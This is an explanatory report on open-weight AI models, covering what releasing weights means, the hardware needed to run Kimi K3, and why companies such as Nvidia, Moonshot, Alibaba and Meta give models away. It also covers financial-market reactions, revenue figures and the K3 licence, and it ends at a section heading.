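# Open-weight AI models: the economics of releasing them and the consequences for security

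## What it means to release a model's weights

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights, the parameters learned in training, anyone can download, run and change. A closed model stays on machines that its developer or an authorised partner controls, and outsiders can use it only as a service. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is open-weight, while Claude, from the American company Anthropic, is closed. *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, an overview by the software-industry analyst firm RedMonk, traces the practice of publishing weights back at least to AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012. The practice became contentious in 2019, when OpenAI withheld the weights of its text generator GPT-2, partly because it feared spam and offensive output, and then released them nine months later.

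People now use open-weight models heavily. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes requests to many competing models, were open-weight. Customers of a marketplace tend to shop around, so this figure probably overstates open-weight models' share of the whole market. Security agencies watch these models because once people run a model on their own machines, its developer cannot supervise what they do with it.

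### Weights, and two ways of reaching them

A language model is a program that takes in text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and computes which token is likely to come next. Most of the computation is multiplication and addition. Suppose a unit inside the model receives the numbers 3 and 5, and the weights on those inputs are 0.2 and −0.1. In simplified form, the unit multiplies each number by its weight, adds the results (0.6 and −0.5), and passes 0.1 on to the units after it.

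A model's weights start out as random numbers, and training adjusts them. The training program gives the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction with the token that actually came next, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After an enormous number of repetitions, the weights hold what the model has learned about subjects such as grammar, chemistry and Python, though someone who opened the file would see only numbers. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the company's own description of its model, reports that the model has 2.8 trillion weights.

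The code that runs a finished model is short compared with its weights. Developers spend their money on producing the weights, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

Running a trained model to produce output is called inference. With a closed model, inference happens on the provider's computers. The user sends a request and receives an answer, usually at a price per million tokens. The provider can read the request, block it, or replace the model with a different version overnight. With a downloaded model, inference happens on the user's own computer and requires no contact with the developer.

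Bengio and colleagues give examples of several degrees of access short of letting people download the weights. Google never let the public use its Flamingo model. People can use Midjourney's image generator only through particular applications, whereas Anthropic lets programmers send requests to Claude from their own software. OpenAI went further with GPT-5 and let customers fine-tune it, which means training it further on new examples, but they cannot download the weights. A model's level of access can also change. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026 and promised to release the weights, but the model remained closed until the company posted them on July 27.

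### Why open-weight is not open source

Most downloadable models are not open source, although many people use the term for all of them. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a separate definition for AI. Under that definition, the developer must let anyone use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose, and must supply what they need to do so: the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system".

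Kimi K3 falls well short of that. NVIDIA's listing for the model marks the size of the training text, and how Moonshot collected and labelled it, as undisclosed. Moonshot does not claim otherwise, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, credited the company with consistently writing "open weight" in its own materials. None of the sixteen notable open releases Mozilla examined came with the data recipe the definition asks for.

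The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* lists Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, and OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, among the models that volunteers checked and found to qualify as open source. Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed the check. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, puts Nvidia's Nemotron models in between, since Nvidia publishes much of the training data but not all of it.

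People disagree about how much training data a developer should publish. Some advocates want every document released, arguing that nobody can reproduce or fully audit a model otherwise. The Open Source Initiative lets developers describe data that they cannot legally share, such as medical records, and argues that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. Both sides agree that releasing only the weights is not enough. A buyer who has only the weights can test how a model behaves and change it, but cannot find out what it was trained on or rebuild it from scratch. The missing data hardly matters to someone who wants to misuse the model, because they need only the weights and the code to run them.

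### What the downloader gains and the developer gives up

A hospital that downloads an open-weight model can copy the files to its own servers and run them with free software, so patient records need never leave the building. The version its staff tested in March will still be available and unchanged in December, because no provider can alter or retire it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), counts both privacy and stability among the benefits of open weights.

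The hospital can then fine-tune the model on a few thousand of its own discharge letters. Fine-tuning adjusts the same weights that the original training set, with far less computation. Medical notes are one of the uses that Bengio and colleagues mention, along with legal drafting and minority languages that the big developers neglect. (The same procedure can undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.)

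If the model is too big for the hospital's servers, the staff can compress it. Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits. Rounding every weight to four bits cuts the file to a quarter of its size but usually makes the model somewhat less accurate. The staff can also train a smaller model to imitate the large one's outputs, a method called distillation. The hospital can share its altered version with other hospitals or post it publicly, within the limits of the licence.

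All of this can happen without the developer's knowledge. The developer of a closed model can monitor requests, filter them automatically and close the accounts of people who misuse the service. These measures depend on controlling access, and AISI concludes that a developer permanently loses them by publishing the weights.

The developer also loses the ability to fix every copy of the model. When a company finds a fault in a closed model, it changes the model on its own machines and every customer gets the new version. With an open-weight model, it can only publish corrected weights and hope that people switch. It also can't fully withdraw the model. Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing weights, can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier for casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can go on using it or post it somewhere else.

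Some control over a model's use remains after its weights are released. Moonshot can still ban people from its own Kimi service, and hosting providers, which run models on their own machines and sell access, can monitor their customers. But there is no longer any assurance that a given use will pass through a machine where somebody could stop it.

A developer can withhold a model's weights and publish them later, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 after nine months, but it cannot undo publication. Closed weights stay closed only as long as nobody steals them. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they warn that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

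### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

Much of the worry about releasing a model's weights, which nobody can undo, concerns breaking into computers. A bicycle lock can illustrate the basic terms. Suppose a company has sold a hundred thousand locks that open when someone pushes the barrel of a pen into the keyhole and twists. The flaw in the lock is a vulnerability, and the pen trick is an exploit, a working method of taking advantage of the flaw. The flaw is a zero-day vulnerability until the company learns of it, because the company has had zero days to fix it.

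When the company finds out, it designs a better cylinder and mails one to every owner. Owners remain at risk until they fit it, which takes days or months. During that time, any thief who gets a new cylinder can compare it with the old one and work out the flaw. In software, the fix is called a patch, and the time between a patch becoming public and users installing it is the patch gap.

An attacker can try the same software exploit on thousands of systems at once, from another continent. AI models can do part of the work for both attackers and defenders. AISI tests models on tasks that include finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Bengio and colleagues cite AI agents that found previously unknown flaws, which helps defenders patch them early.

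### Free to download, not free to run

Anyone can download Kimi K3 without paying Moonshot AI, but running it takes serious equipment. Its 2.8 trillion weights would fill 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, or 1.4 terabytes at four bits. Moonshot prepared the model for four-bit weights during its later training and published it in that form. The files total 1.56 terabytes by Willison's account, slightly more than 1.4 because some parts use more than four bits per weight. Nearly all of this has to sit in the fast memory of AI chips for the model to answer at a useful speed. A good consumer graphics card has only a few dozen gigabytes of such memory.

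K3's design saves a lot of computation but little memory. Nearly every layer contains 896 small sub-networks, called experts, and the model selects 16 of them for each token. Each token therefore uses about 104 billion weights, less than 4 per cent of the total. But the next token may need a different 16, so the machine has to keep all 896 in memory.

At the low end, eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, which fit in one large server, have enough memory for the weights. Northflank, a hosting company, reports that Moonshot recommends clusters of 64 or more chips for production use and has published no minimum configuration.

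Small models need much less hardware. IBM's Granite models have 30 billion weights or fewer, and at four bits per weight, 30 billion weights take up 15 gigabytes, which fits on a single good graphics card. Mozilla describes an even smaller model that runs on a phone and lets farmers in East Africa get a diagnosis by pointing the camera at a cassava leaf, even without a signal.

Smaller models are less capable. On a general index of AI ability, Mozilla found that the best model that fits on one server scored ten points below the top model, and the best that fits on one chip scored twenty-three points below it. The best open-weight model trailed the best closed one by only about three points, so a user gives up far more ability by requiring a model that runs on a single chip than by requiring open weights.

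Customers who lack the hardware to run an open-weight model can pay a hosting provider to run it for them. On the day Moonshot posted the K3 weights, Willison found seven providers offering the model through OpenRouter, most at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. These customers must trust the provider with their data, but they can switch to another provider, or to their own machines, and keep the same model.

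Users of free weights must still pay for chips and electricity, or rent computing from someone else. Mozilla surveyed 1,411 developers about obstacles to using open models, and they most often named the cost of infrastructure and computing, at 27 per cent. Attackers face the same costs, which keep the largest models off a teenager's laptop but will not stop a criminal group that can afford to rent a server.

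### Who releases open-weight models

As of December 2026, most of the largest open-weight models come from China. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranks Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models. Its Chinese rivals include Z.ai's GLM-5.3, DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Alibaba's Qwen family. The leading American model is Amazon's Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion parameters and was released on 1 December. Amazon's table of competitors (Amazon, 2026) also lists Large 4 from the French company Mistral, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and Meta's Muse Spark Open. OpenAI keeps its main models closed but has released two smaller open-weight ones, called gpt-oss, which suit local hardware, as do Google's Gemma and IBM's Granite. Several of these companies make their money from other businesses, such as selling chips (Nvidia) or renting out computers (Amazon and Alibaba).

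## Why companies give away models that are expensive to train

A company that posts its weights online gives every competitor a working copy of a model that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. A chip maker or cloud company can hope to earn the money back elsewhere, but the case for other developers is less obvious. *What comes next with open models*, an essay in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, attributes most recent open releases to "hope, principle, or generosity" and argues that very few businesses have a real monetary reason to build open models. That may be too harsh, since companies have at least five self-interested motives for publishing weights, and most companies act on more than one.

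### Selling what a model needs

Two products are complements when a fall in the price of one makes people buy more of the other. When printers get cheaper, people buy more ink, so an ink company gains even if another company makes the printers. AI models run on chips, so a company that sells chips, or rents out computers that use them, gains when models get cheaper.

Interconnects calls Nvidia the one company with a great reason to be open, because people who build on open models buy its chips, and working with them helps Nvidia learn what to design next. Yoav Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, points to a defensive benefit in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026). If a few giant laboratories did nearly all the world's training and inference, each could afford to develop its own chips instead of buying Nvidia's. Open models help thousands of smaller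 customers, which could not afford to develop chips, stay in business.

Suppose a chip seller spends $500 million training a model, gives it away, and keeps 60 cents of every dollar of chip sales after paying for the chips. To recover the training cost, the release has to bring in about $833 million in additional chip sales ($500 million ÷ 0.6). *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), a paper by an economist at Italy's central bank, puts Nvidia's revenue at $82 billion for the quarter ending in April 2026, so the additional sales would equal about 1% of Nvidia's revenue for that quarter.

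A cloud company would find it harder to recover the $500 million. If it keeps only 30 cents of each dollar of sales, it needs about $1.67 billion in extra sales. Its rivals can also host the free model. If they win four of every five extra dollars that customers spend on running it, the release must raise spending across the industry by more than $8 billion. Giving models away therefore suits a dominant supplier with high margins much better than one cloud company among several. A developer with no chips, cloud or other complement to sell cannot recover its $500 million this way.

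Some cloud companies give away their models and charge customers for hosting and running them. Alibaba does this with Qwen on Alibaba Cloud, and IBM does it with Granite on its own platform. The November 2026 revision of *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an August 2026 count of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Qwen. Each derivative needs computing power to run, but its owner can rent that from a competitor of Alibaba, such as Amazon.

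Open-source software is an encouraging precedent. Taboga recounts that free web-server programs helped to create the commercial internet in the 1990s, and that its builders then bought databases and, later, cloud computing. Microsoft first fought the free operating system Linux but later supported it on its own cloud. But volunteers wrote much of that software, while training a model requires paying for chips and power. Interconnects doubts that many companies can sustain the strategy when taking part properly costs billions of dollars.

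Nvidia can also free-ride on other companies' open models, since it sells chips to people who run Kimi K3 whether or not it publishes models of its own. It recovers the cost of its Nemotron models only through sales it would not have made without them, and nobody outside Nvidia can tell how large those sales are.

### Using other companies' computers

In July 2026, three days after unveiling Kimi K3, Moonshot AI stopped accepting new subscriptions because it did not have enough computing capacity to serve its existing customers. It could not simply order more of the best chips because American export controls have restricted Chinese laboratories' access to advanced chips since 2022.

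Publishing a model's weights could help a company with little computing capacity reach more users, because other companies can run the model. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, said in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights would "unlock all that extra compute capacity" that others had already built. Seven providers were selling access to K3 on the day Moonshot posted the model's weights.

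Publishing the weights lets other companies host the model and keep the revenue. Moonshot can still sell subscriptions and access of its own, and a licence can require large hosts to share revenue, but a customer who signs up with another host may never pay Moonshot anything. The loss is tolerable because Moonshot is short of chips and already turning customers away, so it loses fewer sales to other hosts than it would if it had ample chips.

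Chip controls can't be the whole explanation, as Chan acknowledges. Meta faced no such restriction when it released Llama, and Alibaba, which owns a large cloud business, has released many models. For Chinese developers, the controls add to the reasons they already had for releasing models.

### Winning users from behind

Few customers seek out the fifth-best closed model. If its developer publishes the weights, however, customers can run the model privately, alter it and keep it, which the four better models don't allow. Interconnects describes releasing weights as a very fast way to win users and attention, since a company needs only one good release, not a sales force or a marketing campaign.

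DeepSeek, an affiliate of a Chinese hedge fund, became famous worldwide within about a week of publishing its R1 model in January 2025. Such attention can also bring in capital. Taboga notes that in the days after K3 appeared, Moonshot was reportedly seeking a stock-market listing at a valuation of about $30 billion. That was a hundred times its annual recurring revenue of $300 million, presumably because investors were valuing the company on its future prospects.

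A company can use its reputation to fund the next training run only while investors keep believing in it. Artzi asks where the money for open models will come from in the long run, and adds that if their developers train on the outputs of closed models, which is disputed, then the closed laboratories are already covering part of the cost. The reputational motive also weakens as a company's models improve, because giving away a model good enough to sell at a high price means giving up that income.

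### Holding down a rival's prices

Anyone with enough chips could host DeepSeek R1, so competition kept its price close to the cost of renting those chips. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens when OpenAI was charging $60 for o1-preview, a comparable model. A company that makes its money from other products might pay to train and release a model to put that kind of price pressure on a competitor.

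Google gives away its Android operating system and its Chrome browser. Interconnects quotes the investor Bill Gurley, who argued in 2011 that Google never meant to profit from either. He said Google wanted to make every layer of software between its search engine and the consumer free, so that no other company could charge for access. Google and OpenAI now publish small models while keeping their best ones closed. Taboga sees this as the same tactic older software companies used, in which they supply the free layer themselves and charge for what surrounds it.

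Gurley's argument depended on software costing almost nothing to copy. Each additional answer from a model, however, uses chips and electricity, so free weights can push a rival's price down towards the cost of computing but no further. Free weights also don't necessarily take away the rival's customers. Taboga estimates from OpenRouter data that weekly use of closed models from the four leading American laboratories rose from 0.34 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 13.2 trillion in July 2026, even as their share of the traffic fell from 64 per cent to 23 per cent. The figures don't show whether those laboratories would have sold still more, or charged more, without open competition.

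### National policy

Governments may want open models for reasons that no single company has. A country whose models are widely used gains influence over what others build, and its own firms get a cheap shared base to build on. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in 2026, the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, called for "open source, collaboration and sharing". Chinese authorities support AI companies with state-guided investment funds, public computing centres and vouchers that cut the cost of computing and data.

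It is hard to say how far this explains the releases. Artzi thinks a Chinese industrial policy is probably behind the rise of the country's open laboratories, but concedes that outsiders cannot tell how financially independent they are. Taboga warns against treating any particular low price as a disguised subsidy, because clever engineering and commercial strategy can also lower prices. The support Taboga lists makes models cheaper to build whether or not the developer publishes them.

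Companies now also make the patriotic case for open models themselves. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, argues that most of the world's AI will run on open models and that these should be American (Constantin, 2026, *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*). A week earlier, Alibaba's chairman had told an audience in Turin that open source was Europe's only route to independence. Both men were also promoting their own companies' models.

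### A formal model of openness

Xu and colleagues work out mathematically when openness is profitable for a developer that charges customers for using its model. They consider three companies over two periods. In the first period, a developer sells access to its model to an app maker, such as a firm building an assistant for lawyers. The app maker pays a fee for each unit of use and puts effort into adapting the model. More effort makes the app better and increases its use. In the second period, a rival developer offers its own model at a low fee, and the app maker decides whether to switch.

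Openness is a number, η, that runs from zero to some maximum. It sums up everything that makes a model easier to adapt, including downloadable weights, documentation, tools and a permissive licence. If Q is the quality of the app, adapting the model in the first period costs the app maker

c × Q² ÷ (1 + η),

where c sets the general level of costs. Raising η from 0 to 1 halves the bill. The app maker then adapts more, its customers use the app more, and the developer collects more fees.

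The drawback comes in the second period, because much of what the developer published, such as adaptation tools, also works with the rival's model. The app maker's cost of adapting that model therefore falls by the same factor, 1 + η. But the app maker's engineers now know the first model's quirks, which divides the cost of staying with it by 1 + kα, where α is how much people used the app in the first period and k is how much the engineers learned from each unit of use. Both developers charge the same low fee in this period and make their models fully open, since there is no later period to consider. The app maker therefore stays if kα is at least η.

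This leaves the developer with three strategies worth considering:

- **Harvest:** charge the high fee, open the model fully and let the customer go in the second period.
- **Defend:** charge the high fee but limit openness just enough to keep the customer.
- **Dominate:** charge the low fee, so that the customer uses the model heavily and learns a lot, which allows more openness without losing the customer.

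The table applies Xu and colleagues' formulas to one of their examples, in which the app maker earns 5 per unit of use, c is 1, the fee is either 2.5 or 0.5, and openness can go up to 1.5.

| Learning (k) | Profit from Harvest | Profit from Defend | Profit from Dominate | Openness under the best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7.81 | 6.79 | 5.08 | 1.50 (Harvest) |
| 0.20 | 7.81 | 7.92 | 7.16 | 0.33 (Defend) |
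| 0.25 | 7.81 | 8.64 | 9.00 | 1.29 (Dominate) |

When customers learn little that ties them to the model, retaining them is expensive, so the developer may as well make it fully open and earn what it can now. When they learn somewhat more, they become worth keeping, and openness drops sharply. When they learn more still, their own experience is mostly enough to keep them, so the developer can open up again.

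A law that forced full openness could backfire. A developer that had been charging the low fee to build loyalty would lose the customer anyway, so it would switch to the high fee. The app maker would then adapt the model less in the first period. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap when the loss outweighs the later benefit of a rival model that is easier to adapt. With the values in the table, the trap appears only when k is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the top of the range the analysis covers. At 0.25, the law would still do more good than harm.

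The most important assumption is that the app maker always pays a developer for access, however open the model is. Xu and colleagues leave out customers who run the weights themselves, competing hosts, and any other business the developer may have. A developer that published its weights could hardly keep charging the high fee while seven other companies offered the same model. The analysis fits a company like Alibaba, as long as customers prefer Alibaba's own hosting. It can't explain why Nvidia publishes models, because it omits chip sales, and it doesn't cover Moonshot's shortage of computers.

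The results also depend on the assumptions that the two AI models are about equally capable and that experience with one is of no use with the other. When Xu and colleagues let some experience carry over, the customer becomes harder to keep, and both the Dominate strategy and the openness trap can disappear. The paper gives no estimate of k for any real product, and a developer would need one to set a price using the paper's model. The general warning that a developer required to change its openness may also change its fees doesn't depend on such an estimate.

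### How financial markets reacted

If open models help companies that sell complements and hurt those that sell only models, share prices might reflect this. Two studies are relevant, one of them rather indirectly.

In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) measured how yields (interest rates) on US government bonds changed around 23 open-weight and 24 closed model releases between late 2022 and 2025. The window for each release ran from 15 trading days before it to 15 trading days after, and a regression was used to separate releases whose windows overlapped. Yields on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open ones. With all the releases pooled, the effect was close to zero.

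The gap between the two groups held up in most of Björkegren's checks, although in some it lost statistical significance when a few releases were left out. The evidence for the rise around open releases is weaker, because much of the rise fell within the range expected by chance in a test against randomly chosen dates. The models' test scores did not explain the pattern, and among open releases it made no clear difference whether the developer was Chinese. The sample is small, at 47 releases, and the method assumes that the timing of releases is unrelated to anything else that moves bond markets.

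One explanation Björkegren considers is that open models give ordinary firms a reason to borrow money and buy their own machines, which pushes up interest rates. This would fit the complement theory well, but expectations of faster growth or greater danger could also push rates up. The share prices in the study don't support the theory. In 2023 and 2024, Nvidia's shares did worse around open releases than around closed ones, though the estimates are too noisy to rely on.

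Taboga compared share prices after two Chinese releases, DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026. The broad American market fell by 1.5 per cent both times, but different companies bore the losses.

| Change in price | DeepSeek R1 (24–27 January 2025) | Kimi K3 (15–17 July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
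| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| MiniMax | not available | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | not available | −35.1% |

The complement theory implies that a chip seller should gain from a cheap, capable model, but Nvidia's shares fell because investors concluded that the world might need fewer chips. DeepSeek had put the computing cost of training R1's underlying model at about $5.6 million, when estimates for leading American models ran to $79 million and more. The investors seem to have been wrong, since Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion between the spring of 2025 and the spring of 2026. Cheaper models led people to use far more of them, although Nvidia's sales also grew for other reasons.

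Kimi K3 cost about half as much per token as OpenAI's best model, but it used so many tokens that a full set of tests cost only 29 per cent less. Taboga therefore interprets its release as news that one more company could supply a model of that quality. Shares in Zhipu and MiniMax, which sold similar models and had little other business, fell the most. Shares in Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop open-weight models but own cloud services and huge consumer businesses, barely moved.

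That fits the complement theory's account of who gets hurt, but it doesn't show that anyone with a complement gained, and some of the numbers fit the theory poorly. Alphabet has as many complements as any company in the world, yet its shares fell further than the futures contracts tied to OpenAI, which lost 5.0 per cent (these trade thinly on cryptocurrency exchanges, so their prices may be unreliable). Company earnings reports, a wider fall in chip stocks and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran all moved prices in the same three days, and Taboga doesn't try to separate their effects. The three days also ended ten days before Moonshot published the weights, so investors were reacting to a strong model and a promise to release it.

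### Meta's reversal

Meta gave away its best models and later stopped, which makes it the most useful test of these motives. It started releasing models openly partly by accident. In February 2023 it offered the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and someone leaked them within about a week. Björkegren recounts that Meta at first tried to get the copies taken down. That July it published Llama 2 for anyone to download, and by 2024 it was reporting nearly 350 million downloads of its Llama models.

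The usual explanation, which Interconnects repeats, is that Meta wanted to make a complement of its own business cheap. Meta earned its money from advertising on Facebook and Instagram and had no model business to protect. Cheap models would improve its apps and prevent OpenAI or Google from charging it high prices for access to theirs. The explanation is plausible, but releasing models was always less directly tied to revenue for Meta than for Nvidia, because a start-up that downloads Llama doesn't buy advertising as a result.

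On April 8, 2026, Meta launched its Muse Spark model in its apps and smart glasses, and AI Central's *What "Open-Weight AI" Means* reports that it came with no weights and no technical paper. By then Meta had less reason to pay for open models. Alibaba, DeepSeek, OpenAI and others were all publishing capable ones, so Meta could benefit from cheap models without financing them. It had also begun to sell access to its own. The Straits Times' *Meta unveils new 'open' AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026) describes Meta shifting to compete more directly with OpenAI and Anthropic, and a company that competes by selling access loses sales when it gives its best model away.

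Meta has kept its promise to open part of the Muse family. In August 2026 it published Muse Glimmer, a small model with 30 billion parameters, and Wang said the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 would follow. On October 15 it released Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) does not give the version number, but the title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) does. The licence lets many developers use the model for free, but large companies that build it into their products need a separate agreement.

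By October, though, Muse Spark 1.2 was no longer Meta's best model. Version 1.3 was already out, and three days before the open release Meta had launched a stronger closed model, Muse Wonder. Wang told reporters that Meta would generally keep its most powerful models closed "because of both safety and capabilities".

Meta now appears to be releasing open-weight models to win users even though they trail some competing models. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, ranks Muse Spark Open below Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, but notes that Western open-weight models attract far more users than Chinese ones of the same size and quality. An American model in second or third place could therefore do well. Outsiders cannot tell which of Wang's two reasons, concern about misuse or protecting sales, explains why Meta keeps other models closed, because either would lead it to withhold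 the same models.

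## How developers earn money after giving the weights away

Meta could afford to give Llama away because it made its money from advertising. This is harder for a developer that relies on selling access to its models, because other hosts can sell the same model without having to recover the cost of training it. They also owe the developer nothing unless the licence requires payment. Competition should therefore push the price towards the cost of running the model, which leaves the developer nothing to pay for training.

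### How much customers spend on open-weight models

The most detailed figures come from Nagle and Yue's *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025), which uses daily records from the OpenRouter marketplace for May to September 2025. The records show how many tokens customers used with each model, which companies offered it and what they charged. Nagle and Yue estimated revenue by multiplying each model's token count by the lowest price on offer.

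Open-weight models accounted for 20.67 per cent of the tokens but only 4.18 per cent of the revenue, because they cost about a sixth as much as closed models on average. Suppose customers use 80 million tokens from closed models at $6 per million and 20 million from open-weight models at $1 per million. They spend $480 on the closed models and $20, or 4 per cent of the total, on the open-weight ones.

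Even that 4 per cent went to whichever company ran the model. In the week of September 14, 2025, customers spent about $76,000 on DeepSeek's models, more than on any other developer's open models. They spent $2.7 million on Anthropic's. Sixteen companies offered DeepSeek-V3, so DeepSeek itself presumably received only part of the $76,000.

Nagle and Yue attribute the low prices of open-weight models mainly to competition between hosts. Open-weight models with more hosts tended to be cheaper, though the correlation was weak (−0.23). Five services sold Anthropic's closed model Claude Sonnet 4, but all charged the same price, presumably because Anthropic set it. Nagle and Yue had no data on what closed models cost to run, so some of the price gap may exist because the open models are smaller and need less computing.

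Customers also used open-weight models less than their prices and test scores would predict. Using regressions, Nagle and Yue estimated that open-weight models were used 63 to 88 per cent less than similar closed models, although some of the estimates were not statistically significant. *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* (Nagle, 2025) suggests that switching takes work and that closed providers may offer contractual assurances that open models lack.

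These figures are more than a year old. Mozilla's announcement of its 2026 report repeats the 4 per cent revenue share but puts open models' share of use at roughly a third, and gives no source for either number. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, by the investor Tunguz, reports a much higher share of use on OpenRouter.

| Source | Period | Open models' share of use | Open models' share of revenue |
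|---|---|---|---|
| Nagle and Yue | May to September 2025, OpenRouter | 20.67% | 4.18% |
| Mozilla | Published 2026, period not given | About a third | 4% |
| Tunguz | By July 2026, OpenRouter | 69.1% | Not given |

Mozilla's two figures for open models, a third of use and 4 per cent of revenue, are hard to reconcile. If closed models still cost six times as much, a third of use would bring in nearly 8 per cent of revenue, so Mozilla may have combined an old revenue figure with a newer usage figure. At the same price ratio, Tunguz's 69.1 per cent of use would bring in about 27 per cent of revenue. This calculation is rough because prices have changed, but it suggests that the 4 per cent figure is out of date, at least on OpenRouter.

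OpenRouter handled only about 1 per cent of spending on model access in 2025, and its records leave out chatbot subscriptions, direct contracts with developers, and models that people run on their own machines.

### Selling access, subscriptions and installation

Open-weight developers earn most of their money by running their own models for customers. They sell access through an API, a connection that lets a customer's software send requests to the model. DIGITIMES's *Moonshot AI welcomes Musk challenge as enterprise API revenue hits 70%* (2026) reports that 70 per cent of Moonshot's revenue comes from selling this access to businesses. At Z.ai, the Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu, the equivalent share was 86.5 per cent in the first half of 2026.

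A developer has some advantages over other hosts because it knows the model best and can start selling first. Moonshot sold Kimi K3 only on its own platform for eleven days, from July 16, 2026 until it published the weights on July 27.

Contrary to the simple theory, Z.ai's average price for API use roughly doubled between the start of 2026 and the end of August, while its customers' token use rose more than fortyfold, according to Huxiu's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026). Part of the price increase may come from customers choosing more expensive models, as Huxiu points out, but Z.ai clearly did not have to cut prices to win business. Much of the new demand came from programming, where one job can use far more tokens than a conversation because a coding assistant reads files, makes changes, runs the program and tries again.

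The growth may depend on a few large customers. Daily use by Z.ai's ten biggest customers rose 98-fold over the same months, and any of them could move to another host or run the published weights itself.

Developers also sell subscriptions, which give programmers a set amount of use for a regular fee. Z.ai, for example, sells a Coding Plan, and raised its price in 2026. But other companies can also sell subscriptions to an open-weight model. The developer website BestHub reports that the cloud businesses of ByteDance (Volcano Engine), Alibaba and Baidu launched cheap coding plans built on open models, undercutting developers that had hoped to earn money from their own APIs.

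Developers also earn money by installing models on customers' own servers. A bank that can download the weights for free may still pay the developer to adapt the model and connect it to the bank's systems. Sacra's *Moonshot AI* describes Moonshot engineers doing this kind of work for AsiaInfo Technologies and Kingsoft Cloud. Such work brought in 84.8 per cent of Z.ai's revenue in the first half of 2025. A year later, Z.ai's installation revenue had fallen by a fifth and made up 13.5 per cent of the total. Each installation needs its own engineers, whereas thousands of API customers can share the same running model.

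Some developers publish smaller or older models and charge for a better one that they keep closed. Alibaba has offered its most advanced version of Qwen only through its own cloud. People who start with a free Qwen model learn how it behaves, and some later pay for the stronger version. This works only while the paid model is better than anything customers can get for free, including from other developers. If Moonshot publishes a model that matches Alibaba's closed one, customers have much less reason to pay Alibaba.

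### The Kimi K3 licence

Moonshot AI's licence for K3 was its first to require large hosts to negotiate before selling access to the model. The licence starts by letting anyone use, change, share and sell the model for free, and clause 1 requires only that they keep the copyright notice and obey the law.

Under Clause 2, a company that runs a "Model as a Service" business needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it uses K3 for any commercial purpose if its revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeds $20 million over any 12 consecutive months. A company runs this kind of business if it gives outsiders access to inference or fine-tuning and lets them meaningfully control the inputs, parameters or training data. The definition excludes services that merely pass requests to someone else's host, and products that use a model only inside particular features.

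The $20 million threshold applies to all of the company's revenue, even if almost none of it comes from K3. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* calls the threshold "comically low" because nearly every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. A small host can still sell K3 without an agreement if it is independent, but not if a large company owns it.

Clause 3 requires companies to display the name "Kimi K3" prominently if their commercial products have more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. Willison notes that the licence for Kimi K2, released in July 2025, added a similar naming rule but did not require hosts to make an agreement.

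Clause 4 exempts internal use from both requirements, as long as the company does not give outsiders access to the model, its outputs or its abilities. It also exempts anyone who uses K3 through Moonshot's own products or a "certified inference partner", so a start-up that buys access from a certified host needs no agreement of its own.

Suppose a legal software company has annual revenue of $300 million and runs K3 on its own servers. If lawyers use the model only through a feature that checks contracts, the company isn't selling the model as a service and needs no agreement with Moonshot, though it must display the K3 name if the product brings in $25 million a month. If the company later lets customers send any request directly to K3, it must negotiate an agreement.

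The licence does not set a price for hosting. Moonshot and each host have to settle that in the separate agreement.

### The proposed 30 per cent share

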